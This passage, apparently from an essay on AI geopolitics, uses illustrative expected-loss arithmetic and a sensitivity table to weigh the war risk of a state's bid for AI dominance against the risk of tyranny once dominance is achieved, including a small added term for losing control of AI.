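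These answers suggest that precautions might reduce the risk from hasty development more than the risk from concentrated power. They do not settle whether seeking AI dominance is more dangerous than having it, because Saeri and colleagues defined the competition risk as the release of unsafe AI, which leaves out preventive war. Their definition of a catastrophe also included financial losses of more than $100 billion, a much smaller harm than a world war or a permanent dictatorship.

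A fuller comparison would need estimates like the following, which are invented for illustration. Suppose a war would cause a loss of 60, and its probability over the next ten years is 10% if a state bids for AI monopoly and 4% if it does not. The bid has a 30% chance of success, and a successful bid has a 20% chance of ending in tyranny, which would cause a loss of 90.

Tyranny is a larger danger than the war risk added by the bid for dominance. The expected loss from tyranny is 0.30 × 0.20 × 90 = 5.4. The risk of war is 10%, but 4 percentage points of that would exist without the bid, so the bid adds 6 points and an expected loss of 0.06 × 60 = 3.6. Counting the full 10% would raise the expected loss from war to 0.10 × 60 = 6 and make pursuing dominance look slightly more dangerous than having it.

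Anyone deciding whether to make the bid should count only the risk of war that the bid adds, since the remaining risk would exist without it. The next table shows how far each estimate must move, with the others unchanged, before this added risk equals the risk of tyranny.

| Estimate | Value in the example | Value at which the dangers are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war with a bid | 10% | 13% |
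| Chance of war without a bid | 4% | 1% |
| Loss from war | 60 | 90 |
| Chance that the bid succeeds | 30% | 20% |
| Share of successes that end in tyranny | 20% | 13% |
| Loss from tyranny | 90 | 60 |

None of these changes is large compared with the uncertainty. Nobody can tell a 10% chance of war from a 13% chance, so such estimates don't justify confidence about whether seeking AI dominance is more dangerous than having it.

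In this example, the bid adds 6 percentage points to the chance of war and creates a 6% chance of tyranny, so the comparison depends on whether war or tyranny is worse. People have long disagreed about this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view to the slogan when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, saying it would be better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk the end of humanity.

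The example also leaves out the risk that rushing to build the AI leads to losing control of it. If the bid added a 2% chance of losing control, at a loss of 100, the expected harm from pursuing dominance would rise from 3.6 to 5.6 and exceed the 5.4 from tyranny. Critics of an AI race who think the chance of losing control is much higher than 2% can therefore conclude that seeking dominance is more dangerous than having it, even if they think war is unlikely.

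Some tyranny might also occur without the bid, just as some wars would. Suppose that if the United States held back, another country would have a 10% chance of gaining a monopoly, and 30% of those cases would end in tyranny. The expected loss would be 0.10 × 0.30 × 90 = 2.7. If the American bid removed this danger completely, it would add only 2.7 to the expected loss from tyranny, and the added expected loss from war would again be larger. Counting the danger removed makes the bid look better overall, but it also means that a larger share of the bid's added danger comes from pursuing a monopoly rather than having one.

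The answer changes again once a bid has succeeded, because the war risk of the bid has passed and the chance of tyranny rises from 6% to 20%, with an expected loss of 18. A government could reasonably believe that having a monopoly is far more dangerous than seeking one and still consider war the main danger before starting a bid, because most bids would never produce a monopoly.

Finally, a successful bid might prevent later wars. If continued rivalry meant a 0.5% yearly chance of war for another 50 years, the expected loss would be about 13.3. A bid with a 30% chance of ending the rivalry would save about 4 of that, slightly more than the 3.6 it adds in war risk. The bid would still do more harm than good once the 5.4 from tyranny was included. To offset both losses, the yearly risk of war under continued rivalry would have to be about 1.4%, or roughly an even chance of a major war within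 50 years.
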